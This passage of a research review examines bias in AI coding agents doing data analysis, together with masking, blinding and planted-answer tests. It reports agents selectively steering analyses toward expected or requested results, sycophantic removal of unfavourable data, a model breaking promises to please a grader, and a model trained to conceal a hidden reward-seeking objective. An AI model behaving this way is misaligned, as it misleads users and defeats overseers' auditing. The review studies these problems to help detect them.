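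Two agents also reacted differently to almost the same number. Each ran a simple regression and found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as evidence of the effect. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that the countries differ in other ways too, and planned to compare each country with itself over time. This correction is sensible, and across all the logged analyses it made positive results somewhat less likely, so the agent had not simply chosen a method that would help its side. The bias lay in looking for a problem only when the result was unwelcome, as Birge suspected of the physicists who measured the speed of light.

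The small gap in round one is encouraging for blind analysis. The agents already had their beliefs but had seen no results, and their choices made little difference to the estimates. If the sign and size of the effect had stayed hidden, the agents would have had much less information for steering the analysis toward what they expected. However, the instructions for every round began by asking the agent to recall its perspective on the question, so some of the gap's growth may come from these repeated reminders. The experiment did not include a version without them.

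Miao and colleagues also tested a remedy closer to preregistration. They fixed the target quantity in advance, so every agent had to estimate the effect of the foreign-born share on one combined welfare score. The gap remained, though the agents could still choose the countries, years, adjustments and statistical method. The gap also appeared when the researchers replaced Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4.

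### Why reviewers did not catch it

Most of the opposing reports looked sound. GPT-5.4 reviewed a structured summary of each headline analysis and passed 137 of the 160, or 86%, as free of major methodological errors. The results above include only the analyses that passed. People with PhD-level statistical training also reviewed 40 of the summaries, with three reviewers for each, and a majority of the three passed 31 of them, or 78%. The human reviewers did not know which belief the agent had received, or that an AI had done the analysis.

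These pass rates slightly overstate how sound the agents' analyses were, because another agent had repaired faults in how they calculated uncertainty before the AI review. Individual human reviewers passed only 69% of the analyses on average, and they often disagreed with one another. But the AI reviewer passed analyses on the two sides of each question at similar rates, so careless work on one side does not explain the gap.

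Like readers of a published paper, the reviewers saw the chosen analysis but not the 99 others. They could judge whether the choice was defensible but not why the agent had made it. Detecting selection requires some knowledge of the alternatives. Miao and colleagues proposed a statistic, the m-value, that compares a reported result with other analyses of the same data.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) also found sound methods combined with selective results. An even larger share of its agents' analyses passed AI review, yet the reported p-values bunched just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Most of this bunching came from agents searching over alternative specifications, including different measures of employment. The agents seemed to weigh which choices were sensible as well as which gave significant results. The amount of selection depended on the AI model and the context.

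An AI reviewer can be biased too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools to check another agent's work, along with a false note about it from a supposed authority. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge got right without it. Some judges stopped checking at the first sign that the note was correct, and some invented support for it. Others checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. A reviewer should therefore not know what the analyst, or anyone in authority, expects.

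### Two experiments in which belief mattered less

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration surveys and got a different result. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each under three prompts, to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. One prompt was neutral. In another, they told the agent it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and supported tougher immigration laws. In the third, they asked it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

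The belief prompt had no detectable effect on the estimates. For both agents, the average moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, very slightly away from the stated belief. Among human teams, the average was −0.013 for those most opposed to immigration and −0.001 for those with neutral views. With the belief prompt, Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 4, up from 3. These differences could easily be due to chance.

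Asking Claude Code for supporting results changed its verdicts much more than its estimates. It concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative, and so favoured the hypothesis, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Alizadeh and colleagues attributed this to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code specified in advance what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. When asked for support, it did so in only 8 of 20. Of those 20 runs, 18 ended in support, including at least 10 of the 12 without a rule and at least 6 of the 8 with one. A written rule was evidently not a sufficient safeguard when the agent wrote it after learning which answer the user wanted. In one run,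 Claude Code introduced a new rule after seeing the results, under which it was enough that 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the right direction.

Codex changed less. It declared support in 5 runs instead of 3, while the share of its estimates that were significantly positive fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. A positive estimate counts against this hypothesis, so the fall was in the requested direction, though it may be chance because the confidence intervals overlap. Alizadeh and colleagues instead took the fall as a sign that the request had not steered Codex's choices.

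Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four AI models. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether watching television news ties people's policy views more closely to their ideology. Bertran and colleagues fixed the target quantity for each question and used five prompts:

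- a neutral request for a rigorous analysis
- the same request, with the suspicion that the hypothesis is probably false
- the same request, with confidence that the hypothesis is true
- an instruction to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in its favour
- a harsher version of that instruction, which told the agent to maximise the evidence and not to mention this in the report

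The sceptical and confident prompts led to only modestly different conclusions, and their p-values looked similar to those from the neutral prompt. The instructions to search had a large effect. The share of analyses in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher under the harshest prompt than under the sceptical one for television news, and 66 points higher for programming.

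An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including the abandoned analyses. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the neutral, sceptical and confident prompts, but 53% and 57% under the two instructions to search. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them. Miao and colleagues' reviewers had no such transcripts, which may be one reason they passed both sides equally often.

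### Why the results differ

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | Two opposing beliefs | One belief and a neutral prompt | Two opposing beliefs and a neutral prompt |
| How agents chose analyses | Over ten rounds, with earlier results in view | In a plan written before any results | Freely, within a single run |
| Target quantity | Open, then fixed in a separate check | Open | Fixed |
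| Effect of belief alone | Clear gap on all four questions | None detected | Modest |
| Effect of asking for support | Not tested | Large on Claude Code's verdicts, small on estimates | Large |

The findings most likely differ because some agents had more freedom than others to react to their results. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write a plan before running anything and then follow it. The closest comparison is with Miao and colleagues' agents in round one, when belief also made almost no difference. Bertran and colleagues' agents could revise their work, but they were required to fit 100 models and pick one only when the prompt told them to search, which is also when their conclusions shifted most.

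The experiments also differed in what they measured and how they prompted the agents. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which hides any tendency to favour one of them at the end. They compared agents given a belief with agents given none, which should produce a smaller difference than comparing agents given opposite beliefs. They stated the belief in one sentence, told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, and warned them not to tune their results. Miao and colleagues used longer prompts and included a reminder in every round.

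Bertran and colleagues found a modest effect of belief in their experiment. Fixing the target quantity cannot fully explain this, since the gap persisted when Miao and colleagues also fixed it. The AI models differed as well, and nobody has yet changed these features one at a time. A useful next experiment would give Miao and colleagues' belief prompts to agents that must plan before they see any results.

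### Where the steering might come from

In these experiments the researchers supplied the belief, so an agent that followed it may only have been playing an assigned role. Agents can also pick up beliefs from the text they were trained on. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that agents given identical data reached conclusions strongly aligned with the prior beliefs of their underlying models. These beliefs don't appear in the task or the record of the decision, so a user would have no obvious reason to suspect them.

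An analyst can reasonably rely on prior beliefs when the data are weak, and two analysts with different background knowledge can properly disagree. Relying on a belief becomes confirmation bias when the belief determines which evidence the analyst looks for or how hard they scrutinise it. Miao and colleagues' two regressions are an example, because only one agent questioned a result that both had found.

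An agent may also defend a conclusion it reached earlier in the same study. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro that had to test how accurately models could detect slips. The agent reported that no model exceeded 85% accuracy on its artificial data and that this refuted the hypothesis. In its log, it noted that the artificial data might be harder than real data, called this plausible, and then dismissed it for three irrelevant reasons. An earlier version of its test, with larger slips, had produced 100% accuracy.

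#### Agreement with the user

Developers train many models on human ratings of their answers, and people sometimes rate answers higher when they agree with them. This can teach a model to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether sycophancy affects data analysis. They simulated prices at 50 hospitals, some of which merged, and built in a price rise after the merger that averaged about 4% by the end of the period. They asked 14 AI models to analyse the data. Depending on the prompt, the user wanted "to determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they do not.

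When the user wanted to show no increase, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates than for the neutral request. Allen and Peterson knew the true effect, so they could tell that these estimates had moved away from it, which can't be checked with the immigration data. The models that were most accurate on the neutral request often shifted most. Allen and Peterson suggested that a more capable model finds more ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring what the user wants. A less capable model that never found the effect would also have had less of it to suppress.

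Directly asking an agent for supporting results is a less clear test of bias. If a user asks for the strongest case and the agent labels its answer that way, the agent has done what the user asked. The answer is misleading if the agent describes it as an impartial test, which the harshest prompt in Bertran and colleagues' experiment encouraged agents to do.

#### Pleasing a grader

Reinforcement learning trains a model on tasks that an automated grader scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this teaches a model to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its users or developers want. Because the two goals usually lead to the same behaviour, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the goals conflicted. In one set, the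 grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Further training had made the model's behaviour depend more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

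If graders give higher scores to reports with clear, positive findings, a model could learn to produce such findings in any analysis, even when the user has no preference. This is a possible cause of steering in data analysis, but it has not been established. Højmark and colleagues did not test it. Their experiments covered coding style and honesty, and they limited their claims to those kinds of task.

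Hiding the user's wishes from the agent might not prevent this. An agent that wants to please a grader could still guess that graders like positive findings, even if it knows nothing else about the report's readers.

### Unfavourable days at Meta

Agents have also suggested selective analyses in ordinary use. Meta built an agent to help its staff with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some sessions the agent recommended techniques such as removing data from unfavourable days.

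Users were often looking for a positive result. One asked whether the new version did significantly better in any seven-day period. Another explained that the experiment would become significant without a particular date, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it. Daley and colleagues saw the agent's behaviour as sycophancy. They gave no rate and made no comparison with neutral requests, so their account shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

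The agent could do this even though it calculated none of the numbers in its reports. Meta lets the model choose which procedures to run, while fixed, tested code produces every figure. This prevents invented results, but an accurate calculation on selectively chosen days is still misleading.

Agents also remove a practical limit on such searches, which is the analyst's time. Trying another metric or time window once took an analyst hours, and Meta's agent can do it in seconds. Each of Miao and colleagues' runs included 100 statistical models, took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches, and for exclusions added or experiments extended after someone had seen results. Staff may explore freely when debugging, but Daley and colleagues want product launch decisions to rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration that the team fixed before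 the experiment began.

### How far this applies to interpretability

None of these experiments involved the internals of a model, but interpretability agents often work under the conditions that produced the most steering. Barez and colleagues describe how these agents can choose among probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other tools as they go, and Mahale's thousands of acceptable circuits show that such choices can support many different answers. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built also saw its results between rounds, so it was closer to Miao and colleagues' agents than to those that had to plan their analyses first.

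Interpretability may be more exposed to this bias at the last step, when an agent draws a conclusion from its measurements. Claude Code reversed its verdict on a fairly precise hypothesis about immigration even though its estimates were almost the same. Interpretability labels such as "name mover" are less precise and seldom come with a threshold for when they apply.

An interpretability agent also has to invent its own tests, and *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examined that skill with a guessing game. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule and proposes another three to test. Suppose it sees 2, 4, 6 and guesses "consecutive even numbers" when the rule is "any increasing numbers". Testing 8, 10, 12 would seem to confirm the guess. Only a set that breaks the guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3, could reveal the mistake. Models that favoured confirming tests solved fewer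 games. Success rates ranged from 6% to 78%, and recent models with longer reasoning did better and showed less of this bias. More capable models may therefore be better at testing their own guesses, even if Allen and Peterson are right that such models respond more to a user's wishes.

There are also reasons to expect agents to steer interpretability studies less. An interpretability agent can run a new experiment on the model whenever two explanations conflict, whereas an analyst given a finished survey has only the data already collected. Training text contains far more opinion about immigration than about any attention head, along with ready-made arguments for each side. Users are also unlikely to tell an agent that it holds strong views about a particular head. The size of the effects in these experiments, such as the 72% of the human gap, is therefore a poor guide to how large they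 would be in a study of model internals.

A direct test would take few resources. Researchers could give many agents the same attention head, telling half of them that earlier work found the head copies names and the other half that it found the head suppresses names. They could then compare the experiments the agents chose and the conclusions they reached.

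## Can an AI analyst be prevented from recognising what it is studying?

Researchers can leave a belief out of an agent's instructions, but they can't easily remove what the underlying model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, could list most of the Mary and John circuit from memory. Adding a hidden offset to the new result would not help, because the model could still recall the published one. Masking, a form of blinding, deals with this problem by replacing the names in the data with codes, so that the model can't easily match the data to what it learned.

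### Hiding the names of genes

Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, described a masking protocol that came out of work on a system for finding drug targets, meaning genes whose products a drug might usefully act on. The system used Claude to weigh evidence from several biological data sets. Its answers mixed that evidence with what Claude remembered about famous genes, and a reader could not separate the two. The protocol has six steps:

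1. Identify the columns that contain names the model may have read about, such as genes or companies.
2. Give each name a code, such as Gene_088, and use the same code in every table so that the model can still combine them.
3. Look for indirect clues. A mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer, for instance, points to KRAS, one of the best-known cancer genes. The analyst can rescale such a column, group its values into ranges or drop it.
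4. Shuffle the rows and write the prompt.
5. Run the model on the masked data and, in a separate session, on the same data with the real names. Compare the two answers.
6. Translate the codes back into names.

Cuccarese tested the protocol on four cancers. For each, a scoring program picked 100 candidate genes and Claude ranked the best 20. Cuccarese told Claude to use only the data provided, which described each gene by seven numbers, such as how often it is mutated in tumours. On average, masking changed 16% of the top 20, or about three genes. The masked and unmasked lists both included all 11 approved drug targets among the candidates, so only other genes changed.

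In colorectal cancer, KRAS ranked fifth when its name was masked and first when it was visible. Claude justified the first-place ranking by citing "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", meaning that drugs against it already exist, but the data did not contain that information. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, the well-known gene PTEN rose from 15th to third when the names were visible, while the lesser-known DPP8 fell from third to ninth.

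Some of the 16% may be due to chance, because Cuccarese tested each cancer only once with names and once without. In a second experiment, with five repetitions, Claude was asked to pick 20 good investments from about 500 large US companies. An average of seven picks differed between the named and masked runs. But Cuccarese did not report how often two masked runs disagree, so it is unclear how much of the difference the names caused.

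The mask on KRAS was also incomplete. Its mutation rate stayed in the data, and Claude cited it (42.1%) in its masked answer. According to one summary, both answers mentioned a "codon-12 hotspot", a well-known trait of KRAS that is not among the seven numbers. The prompt may have contained more than those numbers, or Claude may have recognised the gene despite its coded name. If Claude did recognise it, the comparison understates the effect of prior knowledge.

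Cuccarese, the sole author, tested only one family of models and had no way to check which of the new candidates would make good drug targets, so he does not claim that masked rankings are better. Knowing that drugs exist for KRAS is useful to anyone choosing a target, even if that knowledge does not belong in a ranking based only on the data. Comparing masked and open runs measures how much prior knowledge influenced an answer, but not whether that influence did harm. As a rule of thumb, Cuccarese would mask data for a model whenever he would mask it for a human analyst. He would not mask a literature review, where the point is to use what the model knows.

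### Can masking stop a model from recalling an answer?

Researchers can test this with facts that a model is known to remember. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) used 45 boiling points from Wikipedia. The researchers gave nine models 30 of the values as examples and asked for the others, hiding different information each time.

To detect recall, they counted how often answers with a correct first digit also had a correct second digit. A rough estimate would match the second digit by chance about 10% of the time, while a remembered value would nearly always match it.

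| Hidden information | Second digit also correct |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Name of the property | 83% |
| Original scale of the values | 52% |
| Name and scale | 27% |
| Name and molecular structure | 18% |
| Name, scale and structure | 13% |

Hiding the words "boiling point" made little difference, probably because the models could recognise the property from the example values. Busch and colleagues hid the scale by reversing the sign of every value and rescaling the results to a range from 0 to 100. This worked against the weaker models but not the strongest. GPT-5 mini fell to 0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still reached 79%.

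A model can undo this kind of disguise if it recognises a few of the examples. Suppose that water, which boils at 100°C, appears as 50, and a liquid the model knows to boil at 80°C appears as 55. Each extra degree therefore lowers the displayed value by 0.25, so the model can recall that another substance boils at 60°C and work out that it should appear as 60.

Recall fell to about chance level only when Busch and colleagues also disguised the molecules. Chemists write a molecule's structure as a string of letters and symbols, and the researchers replaced each character with another, using the same substitutions throughout. With only 45 substances, they could not rule out that a little recall remained.

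In *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026), Busch, Tacke and colleagues ran a similar test on four newer models and three chemistry data sets. They hid the molecules and the name of the property but left the values on their original scale. This masking reduced the number of model and data set combinations that showed clear signs of recall from 10 of 12 to three. On a set of solubility measurements, it reduced the share of values that Claude Opus 5 reproduced to three digits from 48% to 6.7%. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the same data, the share only fell from 14% to 13%.

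The researchers suspect that Claude Opus 5 sometimes recognised a data set from the 100 example values in the prompt. In a larger test without masks, the number of combinations with signs of recall rose from 47 to 89 out of 264 when models had more room to reason. A mask that prevents recognition when a model answers quickly may therefore fail when the model reasons for longer, so researchers should test the mask at the reasoning setting the agent will use.

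### Working out what the data describe

An analyst can sometimes identify masked data from their structure alone. In *JockeyBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents forecast Japanese horse races from 2024 using earlier records. They replaced horse and jockey names with codes, and calendar dates with relative days. In an additional test with four models, they also hid what the data meant by giving the columns meaningless labels, replacing categories with arbitrary tokens, and multiplying and shifting the numbers by random amounts, sometimes reversing the sign.

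Claude Opus 5 still found the column of past finishing positions. In a race with ten finishers, the positions run from one to ten and each normally appears once, a pattern few other columns share. GPT-6 Astra also reversed the numerical transformation. If the software multiplies each position by −3.7 and adds 20, first, second and third place become 16.3, 12.6 and 8.9. The equal gaps of 3.7 suggest that the original values were whole numbers, which is enough to recover the scale.

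Hiding the meaning of the columns lowered the forecasting score by 0.011 for Claude Opus 5, 0.063 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.072 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 0.135 for GLM-5.3-Flash. For comparison, the best agents in the main experiment scored about 0.52 above a forecast that gave every horse the same chance. Claude Opus 5's small loss is consistent with it having identified the important columns, but a strong model may also depend less on column names.

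The agents might also have identified specific races. Xie and colleagues checked 360 races and found that 350 had a combination of visible details that no other race at the same track that day shared. An agent that remembered the racing calendar and the results could have used these details to identify a race and recall its result. Xie and colleagues searched the records of 431 runs and found no agent that had worked out a date or recalled a result. The agents in these runs made their forecasts through saved programs, so a remembered result would have had to appear in the code.

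Text is even harder to mask. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed company names, people, dates and price movements from news about large US companies. They then asked each model to identify the company in 400 masked cases, choosing from four in the same sector. Commercial models succeeded in 62% to 74% of cases. Details such as the number of shops a company runs or the approval of a particular drug can be enough to identify the company. An agent with a search engine can also look up what it does not remember. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, found that an agent with internet access could identify pseudonymous users of the Hacker News forum from what they had written.

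A more capable analyst can infer more from the structure a mask leaves in place. A mask that worked on one model may therefore fail on the next, so researchers need to retest it whenever they change an agent's model.

### Masking the inside of a model

An interpretability agent usually sees several names that it could recognise from memory. Researchers can replace all of them, but clues to each one remain.

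| Identifier | Possible mask | Remaining clues |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | "Model A" | Number of layers and heads, vocabulary, typical mistakes, weights |
| Layer and head numbers | Random codes | Order in which components act, familiar attention patterns |
| Feature labels | Random codes | Texts that activate the feature |
| Task name | No name | Familiar prompts, small number of plausible solutions |

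Layer and head numbers are the most useful details to hide, because Claude had memorised the published heads by number. Haklay and colleagues printed an example request for the role of "head 9.9 in the ioi circuit", which gives both the number and the task. Masking the numbers would be simple, because separate software already ran their agent's experiments. The agent could request a patch to "component K", and the software would hold the key and translate this to head 9.9.

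The agent might still recognise the task from the prompts and could then remember which kinds of head the circuit contains, but it would have to run experiments to match the codes to those kinds. Masking the numbers therefore prevents the agent from copying the published answer, although it may still expect to find a name mover.

Researchers can renumber the heads within a layer in any order because the heads run in parallel. The order of the layers is harder to hide. Changing an early component can affect later ones, but changing a later one can't affect earlier ones, so an agent could work out the order by patching. An agent that counts 12 layers with 12 heads each can narrow the model down to a few well-known small ones, including GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. These two split text into tokens differently, so an agent could tell them apart if it can see how an unusual word is split.

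An agent that can open the model's files has much stronger evidence. *SELF* (2025) describes a method that identifies a model from its weights. The method still worked after the model's parameters were reordered throughout, which left the outputs almost unchanged. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several such methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after shuffling their attention, feed-forward (MLP) and hidden dimensions. A method that compared parameters position by position did much worse, but most of the others still matched the models. These methods need a known copy of the model for comparison, which an agent with internet access could download.

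More elaborate disguises have failed too. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) cites one attack that reversed shuffled activations almost perfectly and another that recovered a model's entire disguised vocabulary. It is safer to give the agent only the results of its experiments, without access to the weights.

#### Prompts and labels

Familiar prompts are the hardest clue to remove. Replacing Mary and John with other names does not help, because the sentence keeps its recognisable form. "After Priya and Tom finished the report, Tom emailed a copy to" still has two names, one of them repeated, and something passing between them. Without these elements, the model would no longer be doing the task that the circuit is supposed to explain.

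Researchers can instead study something the agent is unlikely to have read about. Khan and colleagues did this when they left two versions of the Mary and John task out of their collection of obscure circuits. This works well for testing an agent, but it does not help researchers who need to understand a particular well-known model.

Labels are easier to hide, because the agent may not need them until the end. Khan and colleagues showed their agent the five role categories only after it had described every component in its own words. Researchers could likewise withhold an existing label for a sparse autoencoder feature. The agent would still see the texts that activate the feature, since these are the evidence it has to interpret.

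Masking is more promising as a guard against the conclusion the company would like than against the one the analyst expects, because for the first it only has to hide which model the company wants to release. If that model and an older version have the same number of layers and the same vocabulary, and are tested on the same prompts, the analyst can't use these details to tell them apart. The mask could fail if the versions behave differently, for example if only the newer one refuses certain requests.

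### Checking the mask

An agent's silence does not show that a mask has worked, since Claude never mentioned recognising the Mary and John task during its analysis. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a more active check for company documents. After masking a text, the researchers ask a language model to guess the company, its industry and the date. If the model identifies the company or the date, they rework the text.

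Dehkordi and colleagues' multiple-choice test also shows how much better than guessing a model does. They chose three wrong companies with about as much news coverage as the right one, so a model could not succeed just by picking the company most often in the news. Guessing from the amount of coverage alone would be right 28% of the time. Laya, a model with public weights, scored 32%, so the mask largely worked on Laya, but the mask clearly failed on the commercial models.

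Interpretability researchers could adapt this test by showing a model the masked results for one head and asking which of four heads from the same part of the network they came from. They should run the test in a separate session, because the question could prompt the agent to look for the answer. The model taking the test should be at least as capable as the agent.

Recognition does not necessarily bias the agent's conclusion. The model that had recognised the most companies did not forecast share prices any better when the company names were restored, so knowing the company may not have helped it. In interpretability, however, the published account is often the answer the agent is looking for, so recognition is more likely to affect its conclusion.

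### Hiding useful knowledge

Masking also stops an honest analyst from using knowledge that would help. Busch and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 examples and had it predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat rather than water. The correlation between its predictions and the true values was 0.72, but fell to 0.35 when they hid the property, the scale and the structure. For solubility in water, the correlation fell only from 0.96 to 0.92, because the model could learn that relationship from the examples alone.

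In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, masking raised Claude Opus 5's typical error about 35-fold, and the model, which had ranked first on all three data sets, no longer ranked first on any. Some of its apparent skill had been recall, but the mask also hid the chemistry that a model would need to make a real prediction. The experiment could not fully separate these two effects.

Prior knowledge can also mislead a model. On a data set about the energy that holds molecules together, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.44 when everything was masked. Busch and colleagues think masking suppressed the model's wrong assumptions. Rescaling may also have helped, since the original values were large negative numbers that several models handled badly.

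An interpretability agent needs to see the words in its prompts to work out what an attention head does. If researchers replaced every word with a code, the agent could see that a head attends to the fourth token, but not that this token is the name of the person receiving a drink, and it could not write a sentence about a company to test whether the head responds only to people. Knowledge of the literature can also prevent mistakes. An agent that has never heard of negative name movers, which are heads that lower the probability of the right answer, might dismiss one as a measurement error.

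Researchers can keep some of this knowledge available by following Cuccarese and running the study both with the names masked and with them visible, several times each. If the masked runs disagree with the unmasked runs more than they disagree with each other, the names probably influenced the conclusion. Researchers can then test the point of disagreement with a new experiment on the model, which Cuccarese could not do with a fixed table of genes.

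## What do tests with planted or hidden answers show?

When an agent explains part of a real model, usually nobody knows the true answer, so nobody can tell how often such explanations are right. Researchers can instead plant an answer by putting an effect into the data or training a behaviour into a model, and keep the details from the analyst. They can then check the analyst's conclusion against what they planted.

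LIGO planted fake gravitational-wave signals in its data partly to keep its analysts careful. A planted answer can also expose an analyst who relies on expectation, if it differs from the expected answer. For example, an agent that calls head 9.9 in GPT-2 small a name mover may have worked this out from experiments or remembered it from published research. If someone had secretly altered the model so that the head did something else, only an agent that worked out the head's role from experiments would be right.

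### Physics data with altered answers

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on particle physics by combining blind analysis with injected signals. It uses simulated collisions from CMS, one of the large experiments at CERN. In one task, agents measure how often collisions produce the Higgs boson and what its mass is, which real experiments put at about 125 GeV. Three other tasks cover the particle's width and the calibration of the detector.

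The agent gets one public data set, a standard simulation and up to 7.5 hours. It may look up published methods on the web, and it must deliver a program that does the whole analysis. The researchers then freeze the program and run it offline on "sealed worlds", data sets the agent has never seen. The Higgs mass task uses 40 of them. The mass and the detector's response vary between worlds, and a world may contain no Higgs signal. Because the program runs without the agent, the agent cannot change the analysis in response to a surprising result.

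For each sealed world, the program receives a penalty:

penalty = ln(σ / σ_expert) + ½(z² − 1), where z = (x − t) / σ

Here *x* is the program's answer, σ is its stated uncertainty, *t* is the hidden true value and σ_expert is the uncertainty of an expert analysis of the same data. The pull, *z*, is the program's error divided by its stated uncertainty. Suppose the true mass is 115 GeV, and σ and σ_expert are both 0.2 GeV. Because the two uncertainties are equal, the first term is zero.

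| Reported mass (GeV) | Pull | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 115.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 115.4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 115.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 125.0 | 50 | about 1,250 |

A program that simply reports the known mass therefore fails badly. Stating an uncertainty of 10 GeV would reduce the pull to 1, but the first term would then add ln 50, or 3.9. If a program's uncertainties are accurate, its squared pulls average 1 and the second term averages zero. The final score is the average penalty converted to a percentage of the expert's score, after deductions for faults such as a statistical model that does not fit the data. A score of 50% means the analysis is roughly as good as the expert's would be with half the data.

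The test needs many worlds with different true masses. With only one world, whose true mass happened to be 125 GeV, a memorised answer would beat the expert analysis, because it would be exactly right while a real measurement scatters around the truth. Novák and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. When they submitted a memorised value to the real mass task, it earned less than 1% of the expert score.

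Using many worlds also makes small biases detectable. If every answer is too high by half its stated uncertainty, the bias won't be noticeable in any single world, but over 40 worlds the combined error is 0.5 × √40, or about 3.2, times the combined uncertainty. The score includes a term for such shared errors, but that term could miss a bias towards the expected mass of 125 GeV. Answers would be too high in worlds where the true mass is below 125 GeV and too low in worlds where it is above, so the errors would partly cancel. Detecting this bias would require checking whether the errors depend on the true mass.

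Gemini 4 Argon averaged 60% of the expert score across the four tasks, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. Results varied widely between runs. On the Higgs mass task, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49%, but its best run reached 89%. Gemini 4 Argon beat the expert analysis in six runs of one calibration task.

The agents were often overconfident. They stated uncertainties about as small as the expert's, but their answers missed the truth by more than those uncertainties allowed. Their expectations about the result may not be the cause, since a poorly calibrated detector has the same effect, and the overall score does not separate the two.

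### A language model with a planted objective

Interpretability researchers plant answers by training them into a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it.

The hidden objective concerned reward models, programs that imitate human raters by scoring a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher ratings if they contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, papers and memos about these flaws, so that it would treat the flaws as real. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws.

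The model also began to exploit the other five flaws and new ones it read about in a prompt. Marks and colleagues took this as strong evidence that it had learned the general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly, and not just 47 habits. They also trained it to conceal this objective when questioned.

The teams had different kinds of access:

| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total hours of work |
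|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after 14 | More than 70 |

Team 1 succeeded through the work of one researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which sparse autoencoder features became active. One of these features was also active on the made-up texts about reward models, which the organisers had mixed into the training data at a rate of one in 10,000.

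Team 2 began by talking to the model and listing its odd habits, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. It found a feature that was active when these habits appeared, and similar features gave it clues to more of them. The team then wrote a prompt listing habits it had found, and one of the most active features on that prompt led it to the same texts.

Team 3 wrote the start of the model's reply as if the model were privately noting what not to mention, then let the model continue. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models. Before the team could search the training data for that term, it found the relevant texts by searching for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional person whose name kept recurring in them.

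Team 4 consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic. It never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

The teams also followed false leads. Two of them investigated why the model treated 2025 as the current year, which was a side effect of the made-up texts. Some searched for coded messages in the irrelevant facts that the model often added, such as the atomic numbers of elements. The model added these facts because it treated them as something that reward models rated highly. Auditors who know that something is hidden have good reason to treat every oddity as a clue.

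#### What the researchers learned after unblinding

After the game, Marks and colleagues studied eight auditing techniques, already knowing the answer. They used a small, unrelated language model to search the training data for texts close in meaning to team 1's sentence, and one of the made-up texts ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model's internals, so team 1's quick success was weaker evidence for interpretability than it had seemed.

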